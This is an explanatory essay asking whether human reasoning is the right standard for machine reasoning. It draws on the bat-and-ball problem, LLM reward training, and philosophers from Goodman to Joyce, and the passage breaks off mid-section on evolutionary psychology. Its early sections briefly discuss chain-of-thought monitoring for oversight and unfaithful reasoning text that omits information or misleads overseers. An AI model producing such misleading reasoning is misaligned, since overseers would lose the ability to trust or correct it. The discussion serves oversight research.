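# Is Human Reasoning the Right Standard for Machine Reasoning?

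## Four meanings of a human standard for reasoning

Reasoning is the process of getting from what one knows or assumes to a conclusion, usually through intermediate steps. Logicians, psychologists and philosophers study it, and until recently humans were the only reasoners they knew well. Computer programs now pass licensing examinations in law and medicine and solve open problems in mathematics, and people tend to judge such a program's reasoning by comparing it with their own. Researchers disagree about whether that is a good comparison.

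Some researchers think human thought is a poor standard. Evolution shaped it for survival, it relies on a small working memory, people can share it only one word at a time, and it goes wrong in regular ways that psychologists call cognitive biases. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the computer scientists Silver and Sutton (2025) call it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best possible medium for computation, and they expect machines to find more efficient ones. A machine that copies human thinking may also copy its errors. In their example, a machine that had learned from experts 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits living in objects.

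Others begin with what people need from a machine. Whoever decides whether to act on its conclusion wants some way to follow how the machine reached it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the safety of advanced systems increasingly depends on people's ability to oversee them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see an opportunity for oversight because present systems do much of their reasoning in human language, where an overseer can look for signs of intended misbehaviour. Silver and Sutton agree in part, accepting that moving away from human modes of thinking may make systems harder to interpret.

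The two camps contradict each other less than it seems, because "human standard" can mean at least four things and the camps often mean different ones. A small arithmetic problem can show how the four differ.

### The bat and the ball

Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the price of the bat is $1.00 higher than that of the ball. What did the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Many people say 10 cents, probably because $1.10 splits so neatly into a dollar and a dime, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

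Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made this the first item of a three-question test of whether people check the answer that first occurs to them. Even those who solved the problem had often thought of 10 cents first: in the margins of the answer sheets Frederick found 10 crossed out next to 5, and never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of others would get the problem right, while people who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent. Both guesses were far too high. Of 3,428 respondents, most of them American students, 17 percent got all three questions right and 33 percent got none. People did much better when the numbers invited them to calculate, as when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. (The bagel costs 12 cents.)

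Three solvers answer the problem in different ways. The first, a person, glances at it, subtracts $1.00 from $1.10 and says 10 cents. The second uses algebra: if the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. The third is a computer program that turns the words of the problem into long lists of numbers, puts them through many multiplications and outputs "5 cents". Nobody inspecting the intermediate numbers can find the step where the program worked out the price of the ball. Researchers use the term latent reasoning when a model carries out several steps of this kind in its internal numerical states without writing them out in words.

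### How language models learn to reason

The third solver resembles a language model, the kind of program at the centre of the dispute. A language model takes in text and produces more, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. In the first stage of training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. For text, a mistake means giving a low probability to the token that came next. Since people wrote most of that text, after this stage the model continues a passage much as a person might have.

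Developers then train the model further by reward. In one version people rate the model's outputs, and the training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. In another, which suits mathematics and programming, a computer checks whether the answer is correct. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from a Chinese AI company, sets out this second method in detail. For each question the model produces 16 attempts, a program gives each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

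advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the bat-and-ball problem end in "5 cents" and score one point, and the other 12 score zero. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far one update can change the model. DeepSeek also rewarded attempts for following a set format, with the reasoning before the answer. How an attempt reached 5 cents did not affect its score.

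A chain of thought is the text a language model writes as intermediate steps before its answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the technique began in 2022, when researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and mathematics when told to think step by step. From 2024, developers trained models to do this without being asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube" and made up a justification for each line. A model with a chain of thought checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and settled on the coffee bean.

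Writing out steps helps a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, because information passes through its layers in only one direction for each token. As Korbak and colleagues explain, a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads that token back in. The chain of thought therefore serves as a working memory, and a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through it. These steps need not be written in a form people can understand, but at present they mostly are, and Korbak and colleagues attribute this to the habits of language that models pick up from human text.

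### What each standard privileges

A norm of correctness is a rule for telling good inferences from bad ones, such as logical validity or the axioms of probability. In the bat-and-ball problem, the norm is arithmetic. The two prices must add up to $1.10 and differ by $1.00, so an answer of 10 cents is wrong even if everyone gives it. Privileging human reasoning in this sense means holding that human judgement determines what the rules are, so that an inference is good because people, or careful people after reflection, accept it. This is a much stronger claim than saying that people discovered arithmetic and wrote it down.

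A human standard can be a performance benchmark, meaning the level of success that people reach on a task. DeepSeek used one when it plotted its model's results on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against the average score of human contestants. During training, the model rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, passing the human average. That average was used for comparison and did not determine which answers were correct. Privileging people in this sense means treating their level as the one that matters, rather than a perfect score or the score of an earlier program. The evaluator must also choose which people to use, because scores can differ widely between groups. In Frederick's samples, 48 percent of respondents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got all three questions right, against 5 percent at the University of Toledo.

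A process template requires a system to reach its answers by the steps a person would use. On this view, only the human method counts as reasoning, and a program that gets the same results another way has performed some kind of trick. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls this attitude "mechanistic chauvinism" and rejects it, using addition as an example. A model that has learned a general method for adding numbers is competent at addition even if people use a different method, whereas a model that has only memorised a table of sums is not, because it can't work out sums outside the table. The same test applies to the bat and the ball. The puzzle is famous, so a model might have memorised "5 cents". But if it also gives the right price for the bagel, and for any other total and difference, it has something equivalent to the general rule (subtract the difference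 from the total and halve the result), whatever steps it uses.

The template can even favour the worse answer. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave questions like Frederick's to several generations of models. GPT-3, from 2020, made errors that closely resembled human intuition, and the later ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them. The later models' arithmetic was better, but they were less like the typical person, at least if GPT-3's errors came from steps similar to a person's, which answers alone cannot establish.

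Legibility is the degree to which a competent person can follow a piece of reasoning. It depends on the reader as well as the reasoning, and it does not specify how the reasoner works internally. People who make legibility the standard believe that if nobody can follow the argument for a conclusion, nobody should act on it, however likely it is to be right. Legible reasoning can still be bad. "A dollar ten minus a dollar is ten cents" is easy to follow, but it gives the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, in which the two together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball.

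Legible text can also mislead readers about where an answer came from. A model might print the algebra above when it had retrieved "5 cents" from memory. That text would be low in faithfulness, the degree to which a stated chain of reasons reflects what actually produced the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three related failures. The chain of thought may omit information an overseer needs, it may contain that information in a form people or other models cannot easily understand, or it may be clear but the overseer still draws the wrong conclusion.

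The three answers to the bat-and-ball problem come out differently under the four standards:

| Answer | Norm of correctness | Performance benchmark | Process template | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents, by quick subtraction | Fails | Scores no better than the people who miss the problem | Fits the steps many people take | Easy to follow |
| 5 cents, by algebra | Passes | Scores as well as the people who solve it | Fits a trained person, but not a typical first thought | Easy to follow for anyone with school algebra |
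| 5 cents, by unreadable computation | Passes | Scores as well as the people who solve it | Nobody can show that it fits | Fails |

The benchmark column is a little artificial, since an evaluator can't judge a solver's level well from one answer and would need several such problems.

### Accepting one standard and rejecting the rest

A shopkeeper who only wants the right price can accept arithmetic as the norm and ignore everything else. Substituting 5 cents into the problem takes a few seconds and confirms the answer, wherever it came from. An employer choosing between a clerk and a program may use a human benchmark, whether the program makes fewer mistakes than the clerk, without believing that clerks decide what counts as a mistake or that the program should work as they do.

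The process template also suits some researchers. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) examines syllogisms, which are arguments from two premises such as "all A are B" and "all B are C", and describes human-likeness and accuracy as conflicting aims of artificial intelligence. It hypothesizes that accuracy matters more for most applications, with the notable exception of cognitive modelling, where researchers build programs to understand people. For these researchers, a program that always answers 5 cents is a failure, because people often answer 10 cents. The steps of a good simulation need not be legible either, since people who answer 10 cents can rarely report more than that the number came to mind.

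Finally, the standard can be legibility alone. A judge who hears an appeal against an automated decision needs reasons that both sides can examine and challenge. Those reasons can include algebra that nobody would do in their head, or even a mistake, because the parties can find it.

In practice people combine the four meanings, sometimes without saying so. DeepSeek began by rejecting the process template. It skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find. The model solved hard problems, but its chains of thought were difficult to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the next version, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of conversational, more human-like thinking, and a reward equal to the share of words in the chain that were in the intended language. When it tried that reward on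 a smaller model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. The share of words in the intended language is a crude measure of legibility, but DeepSeek accepted the small loss to get text that people could read.

Public arguments about AI tend to mix these meanings. After an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem in mathematics in May 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model was "reasoning like a human would", which is a claim about process. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked for "the right answer for the right reason". She could have meant human steps, a method that works on new problems, or an explanation a person can check, and a system might meet any one of these standards and fail the others. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) separates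 the assumption that models must reason in natural language from the assumption that tests made for people suit models, and gives alternatives to each.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He noticed that the game might be unfair to machines, which could do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could be built to play well. A machine that loses the game may therefore still think. Turing also did not require a machine's workings to be legible, and he allowed for machines whose operation their own builders cannot satisfactorily describe.

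In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621. It is wrong (the correct sum is 105721), but an interrogator could easily take it for a person's.

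## Whether correct reasoning can be defined without human judgement

Most people assume that the rules of good reasoning are independent of human opinion, just as the answer in Turing's example would still be wrong if every clerk in England agreed with it. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that the rules come from human judgement because nothing else could supply them. They also argue that anyone who calls human reasoning a poor standard has to rely on human reasoning to say so. If they are right, nobody can avoid a human standard, however badly people reason in practice.

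### Rules built from intuitions

In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a method for justifying rules of inference. He was answering David Hume, who had asked what reason we have to think that bread, which has nourished us so far, will nourish us tomorrow. As Stich and Nisbett (1980) describe the method in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, we defend a particular inference by showing that it follows a general rule, and we defend the rule by showing that it agrees with the particular inferences we accept. Suppose a proposed rule says that "if A, then B" and "B" together give "A". If an animal is a whale, it is a mammal. A dog is a mammal, so by this rule a dog is a whale. Nobody accepts that inference, so we drop the rule. In other cases we keep the rule and give up an inference that had seemed fine.

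Goodman admitted this is a circle but called it a virtuous one, and held that agreement between rules and practice is the only justification either needs. John Rawls later named this agreement reflective equilibrium. The idea is now used mainly in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, but Goodman meant it for logic and for predictions like Hume's.

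The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used the method to defend human rationality in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen, 2008), first published in 1981. The essay begins with psychologists' reports that ordinary people make serious and systematic errors in logic and probability. Cohen found these reports puzzling because the subjects were mostly students, and modern societies recruit the people who run their most sophisticated institutions from these same students.

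*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) sets out Cohen's argument that the experiments could never have shown what they seemed to show. Cohen holds that the only evidence for a theory of how people ought to reason is intuition, meaning people's immediate and untutored inclinations to judge that something does or does not follow. The theorist looks for the simplest set of principles that fits most of these intuitions and tolerates a few exceptions, as a physicist tolerates small departures from the ideal gas laws. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to form such intuitions, which Cohen called their competence, uses the same evidence and idealises it in the same way, so the description of human competence must match the theory of correct reasoning point by point. If people had a different competence, their intuitions would be different too, and the theory of correct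 reasoning would have to change to fit them.

Cohen accepted that people make mistakes in reasoning, but he treated them as Noam Chomsky had treated mistakes in speech. Chomsky had distinguished a speaker's knowledge of grammar from the speaker's performance, which slips of the tongue and lapses of memory can spoil. The bat-and-ball problem fits this account well, because most people who say 10 cents know the right rule but at first fail to apply it. They usually withdraw the answer after adding up the two prices, and the respondents who had crossed out 10 in the margin did so without any help.

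### Equilibrium on a bad rule

Other errors survive reflection. A gambler who has lost all evening on one number may stick to it because he believes it is now more likely to come up. With a fair die, the chance of a six is one in six on the first throw and still one in six after fifty throws without a six. But as Stich and Nisbett point out, many people bet on this belief, and there is no reason to think they would reject it if someone stated it to them. Henry Coppée, who taught philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, endorsed it in his 1874 textbook *Elements of Logic*, writing that with each throw that fails to produce a given face, "the certainty of its coming draws nearer and nearer".

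Stich and Nisbett also give a medical example, in which 581 of 664 treated patients recovered, as did 287 of 328 untreated patients. Both rates are 87.5 percent, so the figures give no evidence that the treatment works. Many experimental subjects conclude that it does, and defend the conclusion by pointing to the large number of treated people who got better. Their rule and their practice agree, so on Goodman's account both are justified.

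A defender of Goodman can reply that these people haven't reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett accept that a little teaching often works. When they asked gamblers how past throws could change the chances of the next one without affecting the dice, the gamblers had no answer and usually gave way. But Stich and Nisbett could also lead people towards a mistake. They told a few people that because a fair coin must give about equal numbers of heads and tails in the long run, a run of heads has to be followed by extra tails. (No extra tails are needed. Ten heads followed by 1,000 evenly split tosses make 510 heads in 1,010, or 50.5 percent.) Some began to doubt the correct view, and the two stopped, for moral reasons, before they had converted anyone. Reflection may therefore lead the same person to a good rule or a bad one, depending on who guides it.

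Stich argues that Cohen's comparison with grammar undermines his own view. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, and no linguist asks which of them is correct. If people also differ in their reasoning competence, Cohen's method produces several theories of correct reasoning and no way to choose among them. Cohen could say that each theory is right for the people who have that competence, but then a bad inference becomes a good one for anyone who finds it natural. Letting the majority decide is hardly better, because most people probably misjudge some kinds of statistical questions.

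Stich and Nisbett considered counting only the experts' equilibrium, but they objected that if "justified" simply meant "accepted by the experts", a rebel who said that the experts had accepted an unjustified rule would be contradicting himself, which he isn't. On their looser account, calling a rule justified means that it fits the considered practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. They accepted that some disputes about reasoning would then have no rational resolution and would depend, like political disputes, on social power and historical accident. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich (1988) later rejected expert judgement as the standard altogether, because ideology or drugs could lead a whole community of experts to endorse an absurd rule.

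The dispute depends on a distinction Stich draws between two readings of Goodman. On the first, a rule's validity consists in its being in reflective equilibrium. On the second, reflective equilibrium is good evidence that the rule is valid. The examples of the gambler and Coppée refute only the first reading, since evidence can mislead. The second is much easier to believe, and it is how most people treat agreement among careful mathematicians. But it does not establish Cohen's conclusion about competence. Cohen compared intuitions with the meter readings that physicists use as evidence, and a physicist can discover that most of the meters in a laboratory are badly set. If intuitions are only evidence of validity, most people's intuitions could likewise be wrong.

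Stein concludes in *Without Good Reason* that whether people reason wrongly is a matter for investigation. *Reason and Rationality* explains that Stein used the name "Standard Picture" for the view that norms of reasoning derive from logic, probability theory and decision theory. On that view, human thought may or may not meet the norms. Kenyon, reviewing Stein's book for *Times Higher Education*, thought that Stein might be too quick to read systematic error as innate irrationality, when it could be a tendency to go wrong in particular contexts. Kenyon also expected the simplest explanation of human thought to include a background of general rationality, since the rules of good reasoning are simpler than the patterns of error. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about people, whereas Cohen had claimed that no experiment could count against human rationality.

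### Strange minds

Donald Davidson reached a conclusion like Cohen's by considering how someone could interpret a language that nobody has translated. The interpreter doesn't know what the speakers' words mean or what they believe, and can't work out one without the other. If a speaker utters the same word whenever it rains, the interpreter will naturally guess that it means "rain", but only by assuming that the speaker notices the rain and believes it is raining. The same applies to logical words. If the interpreter translates a word as "and", but the speakers calmly assert "P and Q" while denying P, the translation is probably wrong. The interpreter can't begin without assuming that the speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent.

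Davidson argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* against the idea of minds that organise the world in a way wholly different from ours, because we could never find grounds for crediting such a creature with thoughts at all. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* stresses the role of causes in the argument: what someone's beliefs are about depends partly on what caused them, so a believer cannot be wrong about everything.

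The argument is good, but it allows for a great deal of bad reasoning. We can easily say what the gambler believes and still think the gambler is mistaken. Stich suggests that when we attribute beliefs to others we assume they resemble us, mistakes included, and that we are unable to say what they think only when they make errors we can't imagine making ourselves. This is close to Davidson's own position, which requires the interpreter and speaker to be similar, not perfectly rational. To get from similarity to truth, Davidson imagined an all-knowing interpreter who must share most of our beliefs to understand us, which would make most of them true. Stich objects that such an interpreter could understand us only if most of our beliefs were already true, which is what Davidson was trying to show.

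It also seems odd for correctness to depend on similarity to people. If an interpreter fails to make sense of some creature, the creature may have no thoughts, or the interpreter may not be clever enough. Davidson would not have accepted that there could be thought we could not recognise. But if he is right, the range of possible thinkers depends on how good humans are at translation.

Decades earlier, Gottlob Frege, a German mathematician and founder of modern logic, had considered minds that reason differently from ours and reached the opposite conclusion. In the foreword to the first volume of *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), he attacked writers who treated logic as a branch of psychology, above all Benno Erdmann. They held that the laws of logic describe how human minds work, so other minds might have other laws. Frege argued that if we met beings whose laws of thought contradicted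 ours, these writers could only report that one set of laws holds for those beings and another for us. He himself would say that the beings had an "unknown kind of madness", because he thought the laws of logic concern what is true, and that does not depend on how many people believe it.

Frege's own career illustrates the difference. After years of reflection, he accepted one of the basic laws in the book as purely logical, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell discovered that it leads to a contradiction. However, it took another human being to find the mistake, and Frege's view does not explain how people come to know laws that do not depend on human thought.

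Ludwig Wittgenstein's wood-sellers are a milder version of Frege's mad beings. They price a pile of wood by the area it covers and ignore its height, so a stack that covers one square metre and stands two metres high costs half as much as the same wood spread over two square metres. One could try to correct them by spreading out a cheap pile in front of them, but they might reply that it is now a lot of wood and costs more. This leaves open whether they are making a mistake or mean something else by "a lot of wood". Riegelnik's *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers* discusses the philosopher Barry Stroud's reading, in which Wittgenstein sought a position between Frege's view that such people are insane and the view that counting and inferring are conventions that people could simply have chosen differently. Stroud argues that the wood-sellers seem comprehensible at first but become harder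 to understand as one tries to fill in the rest of their lives. For example, one would have to decide whether they think that wood appears when they knock over a stack, and whether one person could carry home what two people carried yesterday.

Other readers take the example to show that our concepts are partly an accident of our nature and that different ones are possible. On either reading, the example challenges Frege, who seems to have no reply to the wood-sellers except to insist that they are wrong. It would help to have a norm of correctness that can be justified without mentioning what people find natural.

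### Working out the accuracy argument

Probability theory may supply a definition of correct reasoning that doesn't depend on human judgement. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The axioms of probability require that no credence be below 0, that logical truths have a credence of 1, and that the credence that one or the other of two incompatible claims is true equal the sum of the credences in each. A person's credences in A and in not-A should therefore total 1. Using the axioms as a standard for reasoning still requires a reason why people should obey them.

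The traditional answer is that someone who reasons incorrectly can be made to lose money. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not-A. They will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A is true, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A is false. The two tickets cost $1.20 and exactly one will pay out, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. A trader could exploit the wood-sellers similarly, by buying their wood stacked and selling it back to them spread out.

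Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, thought that this was the wrong kind of reason. It shows that breaking the axioms can be expensive, and Joyce wanted to show that it gives a worse picture of the world. For credences, Joyce argued, closeness counts: a credence of 0.9 in a truth is more accurate than one of 0.6. One way to measure inaccuracy is to take the difference between each credence and the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false), square it and add up the results. The meteorologist George Brier proposed a score of this kind in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It gives these penalties:

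| Credences in A and not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The second pair is more accurate whether A is true or false. Someone who holds the first pair can therefore know, without learning anything about A, that another pair is closer to the truth. The same is true of any pair that doesn't add up to 1. If the two credences add up to 1 + *e*, subtracting *e*/2 from each reduces the penalty by *e*²/2 in both cases. Here *e* is 0.2, so the penalty falls by 0.02. When the credences add up to less than 1, *e* is negative, so subtracting *e*/2 raises them. In Joyce's example, a miser who reports 0.6 and 0.2 would be certain to save a penny by reporting 0.7 and 0.3.

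Credences that obey the axioms have no such weakness. No other pair gets a smaller penalty than 0.6 and 0.4 in both cases, because anyone who holds those credences expects a larger penalty from every other pair. Joyce proved a general result of this sort for any number of propositions and every measure of inaccuracy that meets certain conditions.

The calculation doesn't use anyone's intuitions about probability, and it applies equally to a person, a program or one of Frege's mad beings, provided they have credences and want them to be accurate. A critic of human reasoning can use it to explain what is wrong with a pair of credences that most people would accept. This is about as close as anyone has come to justifying a norm without appealing to human psychology.

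### What people still have to choose

Joyce's argument depends on how inaccuracy is measured. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, without squaring, both pairs in the table would score 0.8 if A is true and 1.2 if it is false. Under that rule every pair's two penalties add up to 2, so no pair can beat another in both cases and the argument fails. A good reason to reject the rule is that it rewards overconfidence. A person with a credence of 0.6 in A expects a penalty of 0.48 on A from keeping it and only 0.40 from raising it to 1. With squared error the expected penalties are 0.24 and 0.40, so the person does better by keeping their actual credence. But preferring squared error for this reason is a judgement about what a measure of accuracy should reward, and the axioms of probability do not settle it.

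Joyce knew that the measure needed a defence and argued for each condition. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, replied that the argument for one condition is invalid, that the argument for another has a false premise, and that the proof fails without those conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, philosophers now more commonly assume strictly proper scoring rules. Under these rules, as with squared error, a person whose credences obey the axioms always expects the best score from keeping those credences. Some critics remain unpersuaded, including the philosopher Alexander Pruss, who argues that someone who rejects the axioms and already has a good way of avoiding Dutch books has three plausible replies to arguments from accuracy.

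The axioms also leave open where credences should start. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 obey them, and so do 0.99 and 0.01. Suppose two people see evidence that is four times as likely if A is true as if it is false. A person who began with a credence of 0.5 in A should move to 0.8, and one who began with 0.1 should move to about 0.31, and neither has broken a rule. Even Coppée could satisfy the axioms, because a person who really believes that dice make up for missing faces can assign consistent credences to the possible sequences of throws. The axioms rule out only inconsistent combinations of beliefs, so to show that the gambler is wrong one has to add that throws of a die are independent, which is a claim about dice.

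Accuracy also doesn't determine which questions deserve attention, since a reasoner could be very accurate about something as trivial as the number of gravel stones in a driveway. Someone who cares four times as much about errors on A as about errors on not-A should replace credences of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not-A with 0.66 and 0.34, because 0.6 and 0.4 no longer do better both when A is true and when it is false. Joyce mentions a similar choice for outright belief. Cautious people may dislike believing a falsehood far more than having no opinion, while followers of Karl Popper, who admire bold conjectures, may have the opposite preference.

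The argument also relies on ordinary logic. The table has two columns of penalties because A is either true or false and never both. Some logicians allow that a few sentences, such as "this sentence is false", may be both true and false. The table would then need a third column, in which A and not-A are both true. In that column the penalty would be 0.34 for 0.7 and 0.5, but 0.52 for 0.6 and 0.4, so the second pair would no longer be better in every case. Anyone who wants to keep the two columns must first use reasoning to defend ordinary logic.

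Lewis Carroll described where this leads in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but will not accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant that if the first two statements are true, the third must be true. The Tortoise grants this as another premise and still refuses the conclusion. Achilles then needs a further premise to link the three to the conclusion, then another, without end. In the same way, a reasoner could check every figure in the table and still keep credences of 0.7 and 0.5.

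A modest lesson of Carroll's regress is that using a rule is different from believing a statement about it, so every reasoner has to use some rules before arguing for any. Some readers draw the stronger conclusion that no inference can be justified. Like a human, a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a formal proof) has to apply its rules as well as store them. The regress shows that justification has to start from some way of reasoning, but it gives no reason why that should be a human one. People who want to justify a rule to themselves, however, have to start with their own way of reasoning.

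So human judgement is hard to avoid as evidence, and people must choose measures, starting points and questions. These claims are weaker than Cohen's, and they allow that human judgement about a particular rule could turn out to be wrong. All these arguments concern the norm of correctness. Even if Cohen's argument succeeded, it would not make human scores a sensible performance benchmark, because it concerns a competence free of slips and lapses, which no actual person displays in a test. Goodman's method relies on which inferences people accept, however they arrive at them, so it does not support the process template. Davidson's argument comes closest to legibility, since an interpreter must be able to make overall sense of what a thinker believes. But a reader can understand that "5 cents" is a claim about the price of the ball, and check that it is true, without being able to follow any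 of the computation that produced it.

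## What evolution selected human reasoning for

If human judgement is evidence about which inferences are good, it matters how that judgement arose. Natural selection preserves whatever helps an animal survive and leave offspring. True beliefs often help, since an animal that is wrong about where to find water may die of thirst. But beliefs that help an animal survive can also be false, and some critics conclude that a mind shaped by natural selection is a poor guide to good reasoning.

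### Cheap and expensive mistakes

An impala hears a noise behind a bush, which might be a lion. If it runs and there is no lion, it wastes some energy. Call this cost c_false. If it stays and there is a lion, it pays a much larger cost, c_miss. Let *p* be the probability of a lion. Running is a mistake only when there is no lion, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_false, while staying has an expected cost of *p* × c_miss. Running is the better choice when *p* × c_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × c_false, which rearranges to:

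*p* > c_false ÷ (c_false + c_miss)

If a false alarm and a missed predator are equally harmful, the impala should run when a lion is more likely than not. If a missed predator is 100 times as harmful, it should run whenever the probability of a lion is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. An impala that ran only when a lion was more likely than not would make fewer mistakes but would probably die young.

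Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, compares such defences to a smoke alarm that gives frequent false alarms so that it never misses a fire. Nesse counts the calories used in running even when there is a lion, so the threshold is those calories divided by the calories lost in an attack. With 100 calories for running and 10,000 for an attack, this again gives 1 percent. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), Nesse used 300 kilocalories and 300,000, which gives 0.1 percent. An animal that runs from noises right at that threshold will flee from nothing 999 times for every time it flees from a predator, even though its alarm system is working perfectly. Nesse thinks vomiting, coughing and panic attacks work in a similar way.

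*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) applies the idea to human judgement as error management theory. Haselton and Nettle think many cognitive biases are useful, whereas many psychologists had explained such biases, including those that Kahneman and Tversky made famous, as side effects of mental shortcuts. Suppose there are nine sticks for every snake, and missing a snake does 50 times as much harm as jumping away from a stick. It is then better to jump even at a glimpse that a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce, although the chance of a snake is only about 2 percent. When believing something false is the more harmful mistake, selection should instead make people hard to convince. Haselton and Nettle conclude that the mind is well designed, but for "fitness maximization, not truth preservation".

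However, the impala's policy does not require a false belief. The impala could estimate the chance of a lion at exactly 2 percent and run anyway. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) object that Haselton and Nettle blur the difference between such a policy and a false belief by defining belief as behaving or reasoning as if something were true. McKay and Efferson imagine a man in a bar who knows that 2 percent of women would welcome his advances, and who minds a missed opportunity far more than a slap in the face. He approaches every woman and gets slapped 98 percent of the time, although his estimate of his chances is accurate.

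McKay and Efferson make the same point about sounds. People hear approaching sounds as closer than receding ones at the same distance, and Haselton and Nettle explain this by the advantage of being ready early. A listener would do even better by judging the arrival time accurately and still getting ready early. A false estimate helps only if the brain can't make an accurate one, perhaps because the tissue needed would use too much energy. McKay and Efferson think error management theory needs this assumption and that Haselton and Nettle left it out.

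Experiments rarely show whether a bias lies in belief or only in behaviour. In a computer game designed by Wilke and Barrett, people searched for fruit and other resources and guessed whether each attempt would succeed. They guessed as if successes and failures came in streaks, although the sequence was as random as coin tosses. This looks like a false belief, since wrongly predicting success was as bad as wrongly predicting failure. But people who knew that the sequence was random could have guessed the same way without doing any worse, because every way of guessing does equally well against coin tosses.

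McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, looked for false beliefs that are useful in themselves, rather than just cautious policies. They accepted only positive illusions, such as people's exaggerated confidence that they will succeed, and the commentary *It is likely misbelief never has a function* (2010) questioned even those. Error management therefore explains jumpy behaviour well, but it is much weaker support for the idea that evolution gave people many false beliefs. The threshold for reacting to a possible threat follows from ordinary probability and a comparison of the harm each kind of error would do, so an animal that follows it is not reasoning incorrectly.

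### Catching cheats and winning arguments

Running from lions takes little reasoning, but psychologists have proposed more specific purposes for reasoning. Much of their debate concerns a card puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) gives a version with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show A, B, 2 and 5. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether it is true that "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other"?

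The cards to turn over are A, which might have the wrong number on its back, and 5, which might have an A. Turning over the 2 is pointless, because nothing on its back could break the rule. More than 80 percent of people get puzzles like this wrong, usually by choosing A and 2 or A alone. But more than half succeed when the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18 and the cards show beer, Coke, 24 years and 16 years.

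*The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) explained the difference by evolution. Cooperation cannot last if people can take its benefits without contributing, so selection should have produced a special ability to catch cheats. People might instead do better with familiar rules, so Cosmides invented unfamiliar ones, such as a rule that only men with tattooed faces may eat cassava root. In one story, cassava was a rationed treat that men had to earn by getting a tattoo. In the other, the rule only described which men ate what, perhaps because tattooed men lived where cassava was easy to get.

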